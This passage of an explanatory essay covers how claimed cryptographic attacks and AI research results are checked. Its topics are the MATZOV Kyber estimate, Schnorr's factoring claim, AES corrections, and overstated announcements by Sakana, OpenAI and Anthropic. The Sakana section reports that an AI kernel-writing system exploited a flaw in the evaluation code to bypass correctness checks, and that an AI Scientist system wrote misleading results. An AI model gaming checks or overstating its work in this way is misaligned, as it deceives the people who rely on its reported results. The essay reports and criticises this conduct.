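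The benchmark's results fit his view so far. Most of the real cryptanalysis in Tier 2 used textbook methods on weakened versions, and Fluri and colleagues don't expect those attacks to work on the full designs. The SpoC attack instead exploits how the cipher treats empty messages and works without weakening it. Extra time didn't change this pattern much. Mythos 5 broke nine more designs at full strength in its sixteen-hour runs, mostly through errors in the code.

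### Later results and what the score leaves out

On 20 November 2026, the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported that an unreleased model had attacked Tier 2 in the same setup. The model found collisions in the hash function Waterfall in 0.045 seconds, whereas earlier work had been purely theoretical. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) notes that MiniMax released what others need to check its attacks.

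Two of its other targets, Blender and LOCKER, were among the ten designs that earlier models had broken only through coding errors. MiniMax's model broke Blender's underlying design. It also recovered LOCKER's shared secret in two seconds, even with the coding errors patched. These results are much more important than the earlier ones, but they would not raise a full-strength score that already counts both designs as broken.

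A script either recovers the secret or doesn't, so MiniMax's claim that this leaves "zero room for hallucination" is true of the recovered secret. Claims about what the attack broke, whether anyone had done it before and how much it matters can still easily be wrong.

In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) leaves part of that judgement to a person. AI agents supply a working example, the code and a control (a comparison test to separate the proposed explanation from others). A researcher then decides whether the evidence shows a break, a defect or only a gap in what the designers had covered. Eight published constructions failed in this process. Two further claims rested on a bad assumption or a miscount, although the constructions themselves were not completely broken.

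Attacks too large to run must be graded some other way. Aumasson notes that cryptanalysts often measure a large statistical bias in a weakened cipher and infer a smaller one that would take too many samples to measure. CryptanalysisBench gives no credit for the inference, even when it is right. According to *CESBench* (2026), which surveys earlier benchmarks, AICrypto includes written proofs graded by a judge whose verdicts the benchmark's creators first compared with those of human experts. Grading this way would let a model earn credit for an attack nobody can run, but a persuasive wrong answer could again earn credit too. Fluri and colleagues would rather express the security games in a formal proof system, so that a model could submit a theoretical attack as a proof for software to check.

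## Human attack estimates that later tests overturned

Past attacks too large to run show how estimates of the computation they need can go wrong. One long dispute concerns MATZOV's *Report on the Security of LWE* (April 2022). MATZOV, the Israeli army's unit for defensive encryption, audited several leading schemes meant to withstand quantum computers and concluded that nearly all of them fell short of the security NIST required.

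One of them was Kyber, an encryption scheme that NIST selected for standardisation later that year. Kyber's designers had estimated that breaking its smallest version, Kyber-512, would take 2^151.5 logic gates, the same unit as HAWK's totals. NIST's minimum was 2^143, and MATZOV's estimate was 2^137.5. About 5.6 bits of the 14-bit reduction came from a lower estimate for sieving, which the HAWK attack also uses. The old sieving estimate would have given a total of 2^143.1, so the claim that Kyber-512 fell below the minimum depended on both the cost model and the attack.

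In the first week of the NIST forum thread on MATZOV's *Improved Dual Lattice Attack* (2022), the discussion was mostly about how to account for memory. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein pointed out that Kyber's own documentation allowed for anything from 2^135.5 to 2^165.5 gates, a much wider range than the improvement. Daniel Apon, who would vouch for the HAWK attack within hours in 2026, wrote that the new algorithms "initially appear correct and well-analyzed", though he had read the report only for a high-level understanding. The weak point turned out to be a statistical assumption that neither of them raised that week.

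### Adding up 2^79 scores

The attacker guesses part of the secret key, and each guess gives a target point. The target lies unusually close to a point of a certain lattice if the guess is right but can land anywhere if it is wrong, so the attacker needs a test for closeness.

The test uses short vectors from a companion lattice called the dual. Each dual vector w gives the target t a score of cos(2π⟨t,w⟩), where ⟨t,w⟩ is their inner product. A target exactly on a lattice point scores 1 with every dual vector, while a random target scores anything from −1 to 1 and averages zero. One score is very weak evidence, so the attacker adds up many of them, about 2^79 with MATZOV's settings for Kyber-512.

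To work out how often the total misleads, MATZOV assumed that the individual scores are independent, like separate rolls of a die. The total for a wrong guess then follows a bell curve around zero, and very high totals are extraordinarily rare. If there are N dual vectors and the right target scores ε on average, the attacker can pick it out from T candidates as long as

ln T ≤ N ε²

N grows exponentially with the dimension of the lattice, so this formula allows an enormous number of candidates.

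Guo and Johansson in 2021, and then MATZOV, made full use of that allowance by scoring guesses in huge batches with the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for computing many related sums at once. Scoring a whole batch takes little more computation than scoring a single guess. This efficiency made the attack attractive, but MATZOV's attack on Kyber-512 sorts through about 2^123 guesses, and handling so many makes it depend far more on the independence assumption.

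### Wrong guesses that land too close

In 2023, Ducas and Pulles showed in *Does the Dual-Sieve Attack on Learning with Errors even Work?* that the assumption leads to absurd results. Their main argument uses only some geometry. If the unit of distance is the typical length of the lattice's shortest vector, a random point in n dimensions lies within a distance r < 1 of the lattice with probability of about r^n.

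MATZOV's attack on Kyber-512 uses 380 dimensions. For that dimension, the formulas of Ducas and Pulles put the target for the right guess at a distance of about 0.84 from the lattice, and a random point lands closer than that with probability of about 2^-96. This would practically never happen among 2^80 wrong guesses, but among 2^123, about 200 million should lie closer than the right guess and therefore score higher, since the score measures closeness. Under the independence formula, however, the right guess would beat all the others about 97% of the time.

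The scores aren't independent because they all depend on the target's distance from the lattice. A wrong guess whose target happens to land near the lattice scores well with nearly every dual vector, so a single coincidence can give it a near-perfect total. If the scores were independent, that total would require something like 2^79 separate coincidences. The independence assumption looks right in small samples because they hardly ever contain such a target. There is the same worry about the wrong-key assumption in the Mythos attack on AES.

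Ducas and Pulles also found a contradiction that involves only one wrong candidate. In 2021, Laarhoven and Walter concluded from the independence assumption that an attacker could tell a noisy lattice point from a random point 84% of the time, even with the noise somewhat above one unit. But a 2022 theorem by Ducas and three others implies that with that much noise, no algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, however much computation it uses. Ducas and Pulles needed no computing to find this contradiction. It applies to a more theoretical version of the attack than MATZOV's, but it shows that the assumption can fail even without many candidates.

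Ducas and Pulles invalidated the reasoning behind the claims but left open whether the attack might work for some other reason. For example, the wrong guesses in a real attack are related to one another, while the geometric argument treats them as independent. Ducas and Pulles doubted that this could make the attack work, and thought anyone who believed it could should supply an analysis and experiments.

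### Testing the assumption in small dimensions

Nobody can run the attack on Kyber-512, but Ducas and Pulles could measure the scores on lattices with 40 to 90 dimensions. They needed enough samples from wrong guesses to see the rare high scores, so they used the same Fourier transform trick as the attack, which let one processor core compute about 2^25 scores a second. They collected 2^45 scores for each of six dimensions. At that speed, one core would take about ten weeks to compute all six sets, and a server with 96 cores could do it in less than a day.

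At first the measured frequencies followed the predicted curve, falling steeply as the scores rose. Then they levelled off, and very high scores were far more common than predicted. Ducas and Pulles called this a "waterfall-floor" phenomenon. Coding theorists knew the same shape from the failures of certain error-correcting codes, whose decoders work on a similar principle. A test with a million samples would very probably have been too small to reach the floor, and would have seemed to confirm the wrong formula.

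High scores for wrong guesses violate soundness. Right guesses had a different scoring problem, which affects completeness and was much easier to find.

| Dimension | Predicted standard deviation | Measured standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11.8 | 20.1 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 24.3 | 53.9 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 50.1 | 148 | 3.0 |
| 70 | 103 | 413 | 4.0 |
| 80 | 212 | 1,159 | 5.5 |
| 90 | 434 | 3,313 | 7.6 |

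The average score for the right guess was within about 1% of the prediction in every dimension, so a checker who looked only at averages would have found nothing wrong. But the scores varied much more than predicted, and the gap between actual and predicted variation grew by 30% to 40% with every ten dimensions. The typical right guess also scored below the average, by 5% in dimension 40 and 18% in dimension 90. An attacker would miss the right guess more often than the formula predicts. Ducas and Pulles needed only 2^15 samples per dimension to test the right guesses, about a billion times fewer than for the wrong ones.

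Ducas and Pulles ran an even smaller test of MATZOV's own procedure, with 100 samples at each of five settings. MATZOV had given an upper bound on how much the correct guess's score could vary. The measured variation was between 59 and 340 times that bound.

They also found errors that were even easier to check. MATZOV had estimated the number of tries needed to guess part of the key using a simple formula that fails even when all the possibilities are equally likely. A short script showed that the formula understated the work by about 15% in a case based on Kyber-512 and by a factor of about four for Kyber-1024, the largest version. Errors of this size would not have changed MATZOV's conclusion. They suggest that nobody had recomputed the figures very carefully, even though MATZOV had consulted NIST for months before publishing.

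Ducas and Pulles challenged MATZOV's estimate about a year after it appeared. They trace unsupported claims based on the assumption back further, to a 2016 paper that Ducas wrote with three others, and they wrote that the assumption had received "essentially no attention" since then. The experiments on right guesses needed so little computation that any of the groups using the assumption could have run them years earlier, at least in the smaller dimensions.

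### An estimate that survived its argument

Ducas and Pulles rejected in advance the obvious repair of choosing settings with fewer candidates, so that no wrong guess should land closer than the right one. The contradiction had shown that the formula was wrong, and avoiding the settings where the error was obvious would not make it right elsewhere. They asked for a new model that would predict both kinds of score, including the measurements the old one had got wrong.

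The dispute was still open in November 2024, when ALMASTY, a Paris research team, wrote in a talk announcement, *Assessing the impact of a variant of the lastest dual attack* (2024), that MATZOV's results had "not gained widespread acceptance". The talk presented a revised attack, which Carrier, Meyer-Hilfiger and colleagues (2022) describe in full in *Assessing the Impact of a Variant of MATZOV's Dual Attack on Kyber*. They revised that paper substantially before it appeared at the CRYPTO conference in 2025. The 2022 date comes from an earlier paper in the same preprint entry, and Ducas and Pulles had listed that earlier paper among the claims that relied on the flawed assumption. Old citations to the entry now lead to a different argument.

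Carrier and colleagues changed parts of the attack, dropped the independence assumption, and supported their new analysis with experiments. Their totals were close to MATZOV's.

| Version | NIST's minimum | Designers' estimate | MATZOV | Carrier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber-512 | 2^143 | 2^151.5 | 2^137.5 | 2^139.5 |
| Kyber-768 | 2^207 | 2^215.1 | 2^193.5 | 2^195.1 |
| Kyber-1024 | 2^272 | 2^287.3 | 2^257.8 | 2^259.7 |

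Carrier and colleagues write that their costs match MATZOV's and are sometimes slightly lower. In the table, their costs are three or four times MATZOV's, so the comparison presumably holds under a different version of the cost model.

Carrier (2025), in *Selected Algorithm 2022 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, announced the result on NIST's forum in April. Ducas replied within three hours. He did not dispute the new statistical analysis but objected to how the estimate calculated the computation required. An inconsistency in its treatment of lattice reduction made the total about 2.5 bits too low. The estimate also left out known overheads in sieving, which add about 5 bits for Kyber-512. The Fourier transform would run on more than 2^100 numbers, so the 32-bit arithmetic that the estimate seemed to assume might be too imprecise to pick out the right one.

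With the first two corrections, the total for Kyber-512 is about 2^147, back above NIST's minimum. But the overheads also apply to the older kind of attack, which works on the lattice directly, and estimates for that attack omit them too. Ducas thought the two kinds were now "neck-to-neck" and agreed with Carrier that designers should not dismiss the newer one.

A judge who rejected MATZOV's argument in 2023 was therefore right, but would have been wrong to conclude that Kyber had regained all 14 bits of security. Similarly, researchers in coding theory had claimed a faster decoding method based on an equivalent independence assumption. Others soon found the flaw, but a corrected analysis increased the running time by only logarithmic factors. These outcomes depended on luck as well as skill, because a flaw in an argument doesn't show how far its conclusion is from the truth.

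Ducas and Pulles (2026) give a better model of the scores in *Accurate Score Prediction for Dual-Sieve Attacks*. It first fixes the target's distance from the lattice and only then treats the individual scores as independent. This is still a heuristic assumption, but it accounts for the shared cause that the old one ignored. The model's predictions reproduced the floor and agreed well with experiments that used 2^48 samples per dimension, eight times as many as in 2023. These experiments reached only 70 dimensions for wrong guesses and 90 for right ones, while the attack on Kyber-512 uses about 380. Ducas and Pulles leave the true effectiveness of the best current attack to future work, so the question in their earlier title was still only partly answered four years after MATZOV's report.

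### Schnorr's factoring claim

Ducas had tested another disputed claim in much less time in 2021. On 1 March that year, the mathematician Claus Peter Schnorr posted a preprint about a new way to factor large numbers. Its online summary ended with the sentence *"This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem"*, which a blog post took as its title. Schnorr was a distinguished cryptographer, and some readers at first suspected that someone else had posted the paper in his name.

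Most fast factoring methods collect relations, which are equations linking the number to products of small primes. With enough relations, linear algebra produces the factors. Schnorr proposed finding relations by searching for short vectors in a lattice, and gave operation counts for numbers of 400 and 800 bits. One participant in a forum discussion started by bahamagreen, in *Undergrad Cryptology*, put the implied speed-up over existing methods at about eight orders of magnitude.

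Unlike MATZOV's claim, this one could have been confirmed by a full run if it were true. Stephen Weis, who factored RSA-896 with Claude five years later, asked for a demonstration on an 862-bit challenge number. Nobody produced one, and the number was not factored until September 2026. On 5 March, Schneier (2021) wrote in *No, RSA Is Not Broken* that the method was at best an improvement in factoring and possibly not even that. One reader objected that the missing demonstration proved little, because the software behind recent factoring records has about 450,000 lines of code and Schnorr might have needed something just as complicated. The objection is fair for a complete factoring program, but testing the relation search alone needed only a short script.

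Ducas wrote code to test Schnorr's method within two weeks. In the output reproduced in the forum discussion, each run made 1,000 attempts to find a relation. The program found 353 relations at a setting of 10, which appears to be the length of the number in bits, then 65 at 20 and none at 40. This rapid decline is the main evidence against the method, because Schnorr's claims were about numbers at least ten times as long. The zero at 40 would not refute the method by itself, since a success rate just under 0.3% could produce no relations in 1,000 attempts and might still be usable. Ducas concluded that the approach might be sensible but would need much larger lattices than Schnorr claimed, and finding short vectors takes much more computation in larger lattices.

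Two months later, *Schnorr's Approach to Factoring via Lattices* (Ducas, 2021) tested the general idea, which Schnorr had first published in 1991, on numbers of 50 to 400 bits. It compared the method with the quadratic sieve, which dates from 1981. For a 100-bit number, the lattice would need at least 50 dimensions before the rest of Schnorr's method took less computation than the same steps in the quadratic sieve. That comparison excludes the computation for the lattice search. Ducas described Schnorr's approach as "a deep and brilliant idea" that doesn't seem to work.

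The specialists reached this view within days or weeks, but the claim persisted much longer. In July 2021, Schnorr's *Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms, corrected* repeated the claim that the method destroys RSA. Yan and colleagues proposed a quantum version in 2022, and Hegade and Solano proposed another in 2023. Aboumrad, Widdows and Kaushik (2023), in *Quantum and Classical Combinatorial Optimizations Applied to Lattice-Based Factorization*, then repeated the experiments and found that neither Schnorr's method nor the quantum versions work well enough to factor numbers above about 80 bits. All three worked for IonQ, a quantum computer company that would have gained from the opposite result.

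Aboumrad and colleagues also explain why the method succeeds on small numbers. Each relation requires a number that splits completely into primes from a short list, and such numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. The lattice sizes that Yan and colleagues proposed grow more slowly than the length of the number being factored, so the list stays short and the share of usable numbers shrinks exponentially. A run on a small number can succeed and still give almost no information about whether the method would work on a 2,048-bit RSA key.

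### A correction for seven-round AES

Some errors are plain miscalculations. In *New Representations of the AES Key Schedule* (2021), Leurent and Pernot included a table of the best attacks on seven-round AES, one of which rules out keys that would lead to impossible differences between messages. In a note under the table, they say that this attack's originally reported time of 2^106.88 is incorrect and should be 2^113, about 70 times as long.

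No experiment could have exposed this error, because nobody can perform 2^106 operations either. Leurent and Pernot corrected it because they were improving the same type of attack and needed a correct baseline. This kind of recount takes specialists some working time but no significant computing. A reader who looks up only the original paper will still find the wrong figure.

The erroneous figure of 2^106.88 made the attack seem only about four times slower than a meet-in-the-middle attack that the table lists at 2^105, and it needed far less memory. With the correct figure, it is 256 times slower. The error would also have hidden Leurent and Pernot's progress. Their new attack takes 2^110.9, which is about a quarter of the corrected figure but 16 times the wrong one. A referee who trusted the earlier paper could have rejected theirs because the new attack seemed slower.

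The table's time of 2^105 for the meet-in-the-middle attack includes the messages, which the usual figure of 2^99 leaves out, so the larger figure is not a miscalculation. The attack's data and memory match those of the 2013 attack that Mythos improved.

Leurent and Pernot also overturned an assumption made by the designers of mixFeed, a candidate in NIST's competition for small devices. mixFeed changes its key after every block by applying part of AES repeatedly. Mustafa Khairallah had found 20 keys that return to their starting value after about 14 billion changes, which makes forgery possible. The designers responded with a security proof that assumed such keys were very rare, at most about one in a billion for cycles of that length.

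Leurent and Pernot split the key-changing step into four independent parts, which showed that 44% of keys have short cycles. The designers' proof may have been valid, but it started from a false assumption. A small test would have exposed it. If 44% of keys are bad, ten random keys have a 99.7% chance of including at least one bad one, and a desktop computer can easily follow a key through 14 billion changes. Khairallah had come close to this test with his 20 keys. He reported the wrong cycle length, about 1.1 billion, probably because the count had overflowed a 32-bit counter, but the attack still worked.

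### Estimates that were too pessimistic

All the attack estimates so far were too favourable to the attacker. This is partly because researchers are more likely to publish an estimate that beats the previous record, and an error in the attacker's favour makes that easier. But Tezcan, Leander and Hadipour (2025), in *Cryptanalysis*, found errors in both directions when they used graphics processors to test published results on the ciphers Ascon, ChaCha and Serpent. The theory did not fully match the measurements in any of the attacks they considered.

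Many of these results are distinguishers, patterns that let an attacker tell a cipher's output from random data. A differential-linear distinguisher uses pairs of messages with a fixed difference and looks for a combination of output bits that agrees slightly more or less than half the time. Analysts usually can't calculate this bias exactly over many rounds, so they split the cipher into sections, estimate each one, and combine the estimates as if the sections did not affect each other. Adding up lattice scores as if they were independent is the same kind of shortcut.

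| Cipher | Published result | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Ascon | 4.5-round pattern that should always occur | Does not work |
| Ascon | 6-round differential-linear distinguisher | Does not work |
| Ascon | 6-round distinguisher based on an impossible difference | Does not work |
| ChaCha | Best 7- and 7.5-round differential-linear distinguishers | Do not work |
| Serpent | Best 10-, 11- and 12-round differential-linear attacks | Work better than estimated |

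Two of the Ascon claims were absolute. One pattern was supposed to occur every time and the other never, so a single counterexample refutes either claim, as with KINDI's lemma. The ChaCha claims are statistical, so refuting them takes enough samples to show that the expected bias is missing. A bias ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many samples, which is why Tezcan and colleagues needed graphics processors to check what the original analysts had worked out on paper. The results they tested came mostly from recent years, so such errors can pass peer review and remain in the literature until somebody runs the code.

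For Serpent, the tests also produced a new nine-round distinguisher that reduces the data needed for the 10- and 11-round attacks. The full attacks on 10 to 12 rounds are still far too large to run. The improvement comes from replacing the estimated bias with the bias measured in reduced versions that are small enough to test. It is therefore still an extrapolation, though it relies on fewer untested steps than the original figures did.

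Tezcan and colleagues tested only a small portion of the published results and don't claim to have chosen it at random, so their findings can't show what share of all such estimates is wrong or whether errors usually favour the attacker. They recommend that cryptanalysts test reduced versions whenever possible, and they released their code to make this easier. The Serpent result also shows why a checker should compare an attack's measured performance with the original estimate. If checkers had tested only whether those attacks worked, the attacks would have passed, the estimates would have stood, and designers would have continued to overestimate Serpent's safety margin.

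## AI results that were announced as more than they were

The attack estimates in those disputes went wrong partly because nobody could run the attacks at full size. AI companies have also overstated results that were much easier to check. In February 2025, Sakana AI reported speed-ups that came partly from faults in its measuring code. That October, OpenAI staff described existing proofs as new. In September 2026, Anthropic reported an enzyme system before anyone knew what it did, and some readers mistook this early finding for a finished one. Outsiders objected within days each time. Some only had to examine the company's own output, others relied on unpublished research, and one question still needs laboratory work.

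### Speed-ups that came from the measuring code

A CUDA kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an Nvidia graphics processor. Neural networks repeat a few such operations constantly, so a faster kernel can save a lot of money. Sakana, a company in Tokyo, announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models write kernels, a program tests and times them, and the models then try to improve the best ones. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a widely used neural network library.

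Import AI (2025) covered the claim that month and added that a Twitter user had examined the kernels and found that some were bogus. By 24 February, Sakana had admitted the problem in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that, in a number of cases, let it avoid the correctness check. A kernel could therefore be scored as correct and very fast without doing its work.

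This fault did more damage than a random error of the same size would have. In the AES attack, wrong guesses match only by accident, but Sakana's system was searching for speed, and a kernel that does no work is very fast. Even if only one kernel in a thousand had passed because of the fault at first, the search would have selected it and built on it.

A spot-check of the ten fastest kernels, which were the most suspicious, could have caught the problem. Compiling a kernel takes a minute or more, so someone could probably have retested all ten in an afternoon. The tests would have needed fresh inputs and separately written code, because Sakana's own code would have repeated the error. It might also have helped to calculate the minimum time a kernel needs to read its inputs and write its results, given the speed of the processor's memory. A kernel that runs faster than that is almost certainly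 skipping some of the work.

In September, Sakana's researchers published a much more careful account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for AI-written kernels. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out the flawed tasks, so more than three quarters of the average gain disappeared. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times and still passed the benchmark's tests.

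These errors came from the design of the tasks. Some tasks compared the new kernel with a needlessly slow PyTorch program. Others had correct outputs so small that a wrong answer could fall within the error the test allows for rounding. If the test allows an error of 0.00001, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass whenever every correct output is smaller than that. KernelBench also tested each kernel on only one input configuration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already noted problems with about 40 of the benchmark's 250 tasks.

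Lange and colleagues then built a stricter benchmark, which varies the inputs and measures running time in several ways. On this benchmark, the system's kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's. That is a useful gain, but quite different from what the original announcement led readers to expect. The AES headline figure of 200 to 800 times was at least based on a recognised way of counting, while Sakana's false speed-ups were wrong by any definition.

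Lange and colleagues used language models to judge kernels before testing them on a processor. They tuned the instructions for each judge on 30 kernels, half of them faulty, and the judges were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. They call this accurate, although about one verdict in four or five was wrong. The screening still makes sense because a kernel that the judges accept must then pass a real test. Accepting a faulty kernel only wastes some processor time, and if the judges reject a good one, the models can probably write it again.

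### Old proofs announced as new ones

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, runs a website that lists which ones are open. In October 2025, Mark Sellke of OpenAI wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then made the larger claim that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades.

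Bloom called Weil's claim that GPT-5 had found solutions to unsolved math problems "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. On Bloom's website, "open" means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Weil's post is now gone, but The Decoder saved a screenshot and noted that other OpenAI researchers had repeated the claim.

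Changing "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" made a correct statement false. The word "found" probably made the mistake easier, because it can mean either devising a solution or looking one up.

No mathematical check would have exposed the error. If the published proofs were correct, a proof assistant would have accepted all ten, because it doesn't check who wrote a proof first. But anyone who opened one of the papers and looked at the date would have seen the problem within minutes. Checking that each paper solves the problem on Bloom's list takes a mathematician, but refuting Weil's claim didn't require that check.

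One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of novelty, as with the false lemma about KINDI. OpenAI's staff could have called the solutions new to the best of their knowledge, as Fluri and colleagues did with their own findings, but that would have been odd because the result they were announcing was itself a set of counterexamples, namely earlier solutions.

GPT-5's search was still useful, because it found papers that Bloom had missed, and he knows these problems as well as anyone. Weil was wrong about the ten solutions, but within a few months AI systems did solve Erdős problems that were open. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 produced an argument for number 728 on Bloom's list, and Harmonic's system Aristotle turned it into a proof that Lean could check. AI solved much more famous problems later that year.

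### An enzyme system with no known function

Anthropic's enzyme claim is harder to judge because some parts of it have much better evidence than others. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system. It occurs in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against such viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. CRISPR's most recognisable feature is a row of repeated DNA sequences.

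The technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Anthropic's researchers asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

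The finding came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had the same pattern, and looked for earlier papers. Anthropic named the system ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. It has none of the genes that normally accompany CRISPR.

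| Claim about ART | Evidence by late October 2026 | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| A row of repeats sits beside the enzyme's gene | The DNA sequences | A short program that counts repeats |
| The repeats give rise to a set of distinct RNAs | Anthropic's laboratory tests and published data from one phage | The same tests in another laboratory |
| The enzyme copies RNA into DNA | Its resemblance to enzymes that do | A laboratory test of the enzyme |
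| The enzyme works on the RNAs from the repeats | Their position next to each other | A laboratory test of the two together |
| The system helps the phage | High RNA levels, which are only suggestive | Infections with and without the system |

The RNA data are the strongest sign that ART does something. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, up to 8% of the viral RNA came from the repeats 15 minutes after infection, which would be surprisingly high if the repeats were nonfunctional remnants. But Yoon and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme was active. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), still describes the function as unknown in a version last changed on 28 October.

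Anthropic disclosed these gaps from the start, but some coverage still overstated the result. The summary of *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026), an item from the journalists' society SEJ, described enzymes "that work in a new way", although nobody had yet shown that they worked at all. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, was clearer that the function was unknown, but the article's subheading still called the work a major advancement because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own.

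The announcement also encouraged high expectations by opening with restriction enzymes, which launched the biotechnology industry, then the enzyme behind PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, and then CRISPR. The comparison is fair in that all three began with someone noticing something odd in nature. But researchers first described CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and did not show by experiment what they were for until 2007. Many other oddities presumably led nowhere, and there is no reason to list those in an announcement.

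Some biologists thought "discovery" was the wrong word. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer who read the technical report for Anthropic, was more positive. He called the finding "genuinely intriguing" but said only that it merited further investigation.

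Neither a cheap check nor an expert who only reads the sequences can establish the function. Anthropic's work on protein design is easier to assess. Claude designed binders, which are small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic said they worked. A laboratory test can measure whether a binder attaches to its target, which is almost exactly what Anthropic claimed.

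Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that two of the targets came from a testing company's most recent competitions, so that Claude could not copy earlier successes from its training data or the internet. Claude also had to check that its designs were original. Claude's check of its own work is weak evidence of originality, but that weakness matters less because the targets were recent.

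### Who found it first, and with how much help

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the novelty of ART within days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) summarises both sides. Mestre said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years, after he came across them in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many researchers knew about these systems.

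Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on ART. It had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a system similar in some ways. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, so Anthropic has a reasonable case for calling ART new to the literature. But most people who read "novel" would assume that nobody else knew about it.

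The agent's literature search could not have settled this, because Mestre's work was not in the literature. A few calls to specialists in phage enzymes might have settled it. Such calls cost little money, but a company has to know whom to call and may hesitate to describe an unpublished finding to possible competitors.

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he also worried that Anthropic might have used those conversations to train later models. Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them, but Mestre stopped using Claude anyway.

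No public evidence shows that Mestre's data reached the model, and the model could have found the repeats without it, since they are visible to anyone who reads the right stretch of DNA. Yoon and colleagues also report signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which fits their account that the agent noticed the pattern. But a transcript can't show everything a model absorbed during training, just as instructions not to recall a published attack could not rule out recall in CryptanalysisBench. Anthropic could search its training data for the team's nickname and sequences, which Mestre cannot do himself, and could let an outsider observe the search.

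If the two groups did work independently, their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real, even though it weakens Anthropic's claim to novelty. The separate discovery of the cross-ratio method supported the AES attack in much the same way.

The dispute also concerns how independently Claude worked. In its summary of the story, the Irish Times said a scientist had cast doubt on the claim that Anthropic's AI made the breakthrough independently. Hunt (2026) was still covering the argument on 8 October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

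Anthropic's descriptions of the human role differ. The announcement limited its scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work". Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to the technical report, the agents searched without human intervention, and afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". So the announcement's wording may be accurate for the search, but it understates the human role in the project as a whole.

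People also made important choices before and after the search. They picked a family of enzymes in which Mestre's team had already found something, and from the agents' 19 reports they chose one system to announce. Readers can't tell how many of the other reports described known systems or mistakes, which would help them judge how much judgement the agents had supplied. An outside biologist with the original prompt, all 19 reports and the complete transcripts could probably settle most of the dispute about guidance without any laboratory work.

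### How often AI-written papers claim too much

These three cases became known because the announcements were prominent and somebody objected, so they can't show how common overstatement is. A few studies in 2025 directly examined papers written by AI systems, and they document the kinds of error well but give hardly any error rates.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) assesses an earlier Sakana system that was supposed to carry out whole research projects. The system completed seven experiments and wrote a six-to-eight-page paper about each. The evaluators found the results sections often inadequate or misleading, with no confidence intervals or other measure of uncertainty. In one paper, the system claimed to have developed an energy-efficient method. Part of its evidence was that training time fell from 116 seconds to 115, but the method also used more memory. Repeating both runs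 a few times would have shown whether the one-second difference was more than ordinary variation.

The same system also made the novelty error. One experiment used a technique called e-fold cross-validation, but the paper cited none of the existing work on it. That work used exactly the same name, so a search for the name in a public search engine for scientific papers would have caught the omission. The seven papers had 34 references in total, only five of them from 2020 or later.

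Seven papers are far too few to estimate a useful rate, and the evaluators did not say how many were misleading. Even if all seven were misleading, the true rate could be as low as 65% at the 95% confidence level. Any figure would also be out of date, because current models are much more capable than the ones used in the 2025 systems. They may make fewer of these errors, or make errors that are harder to notice.

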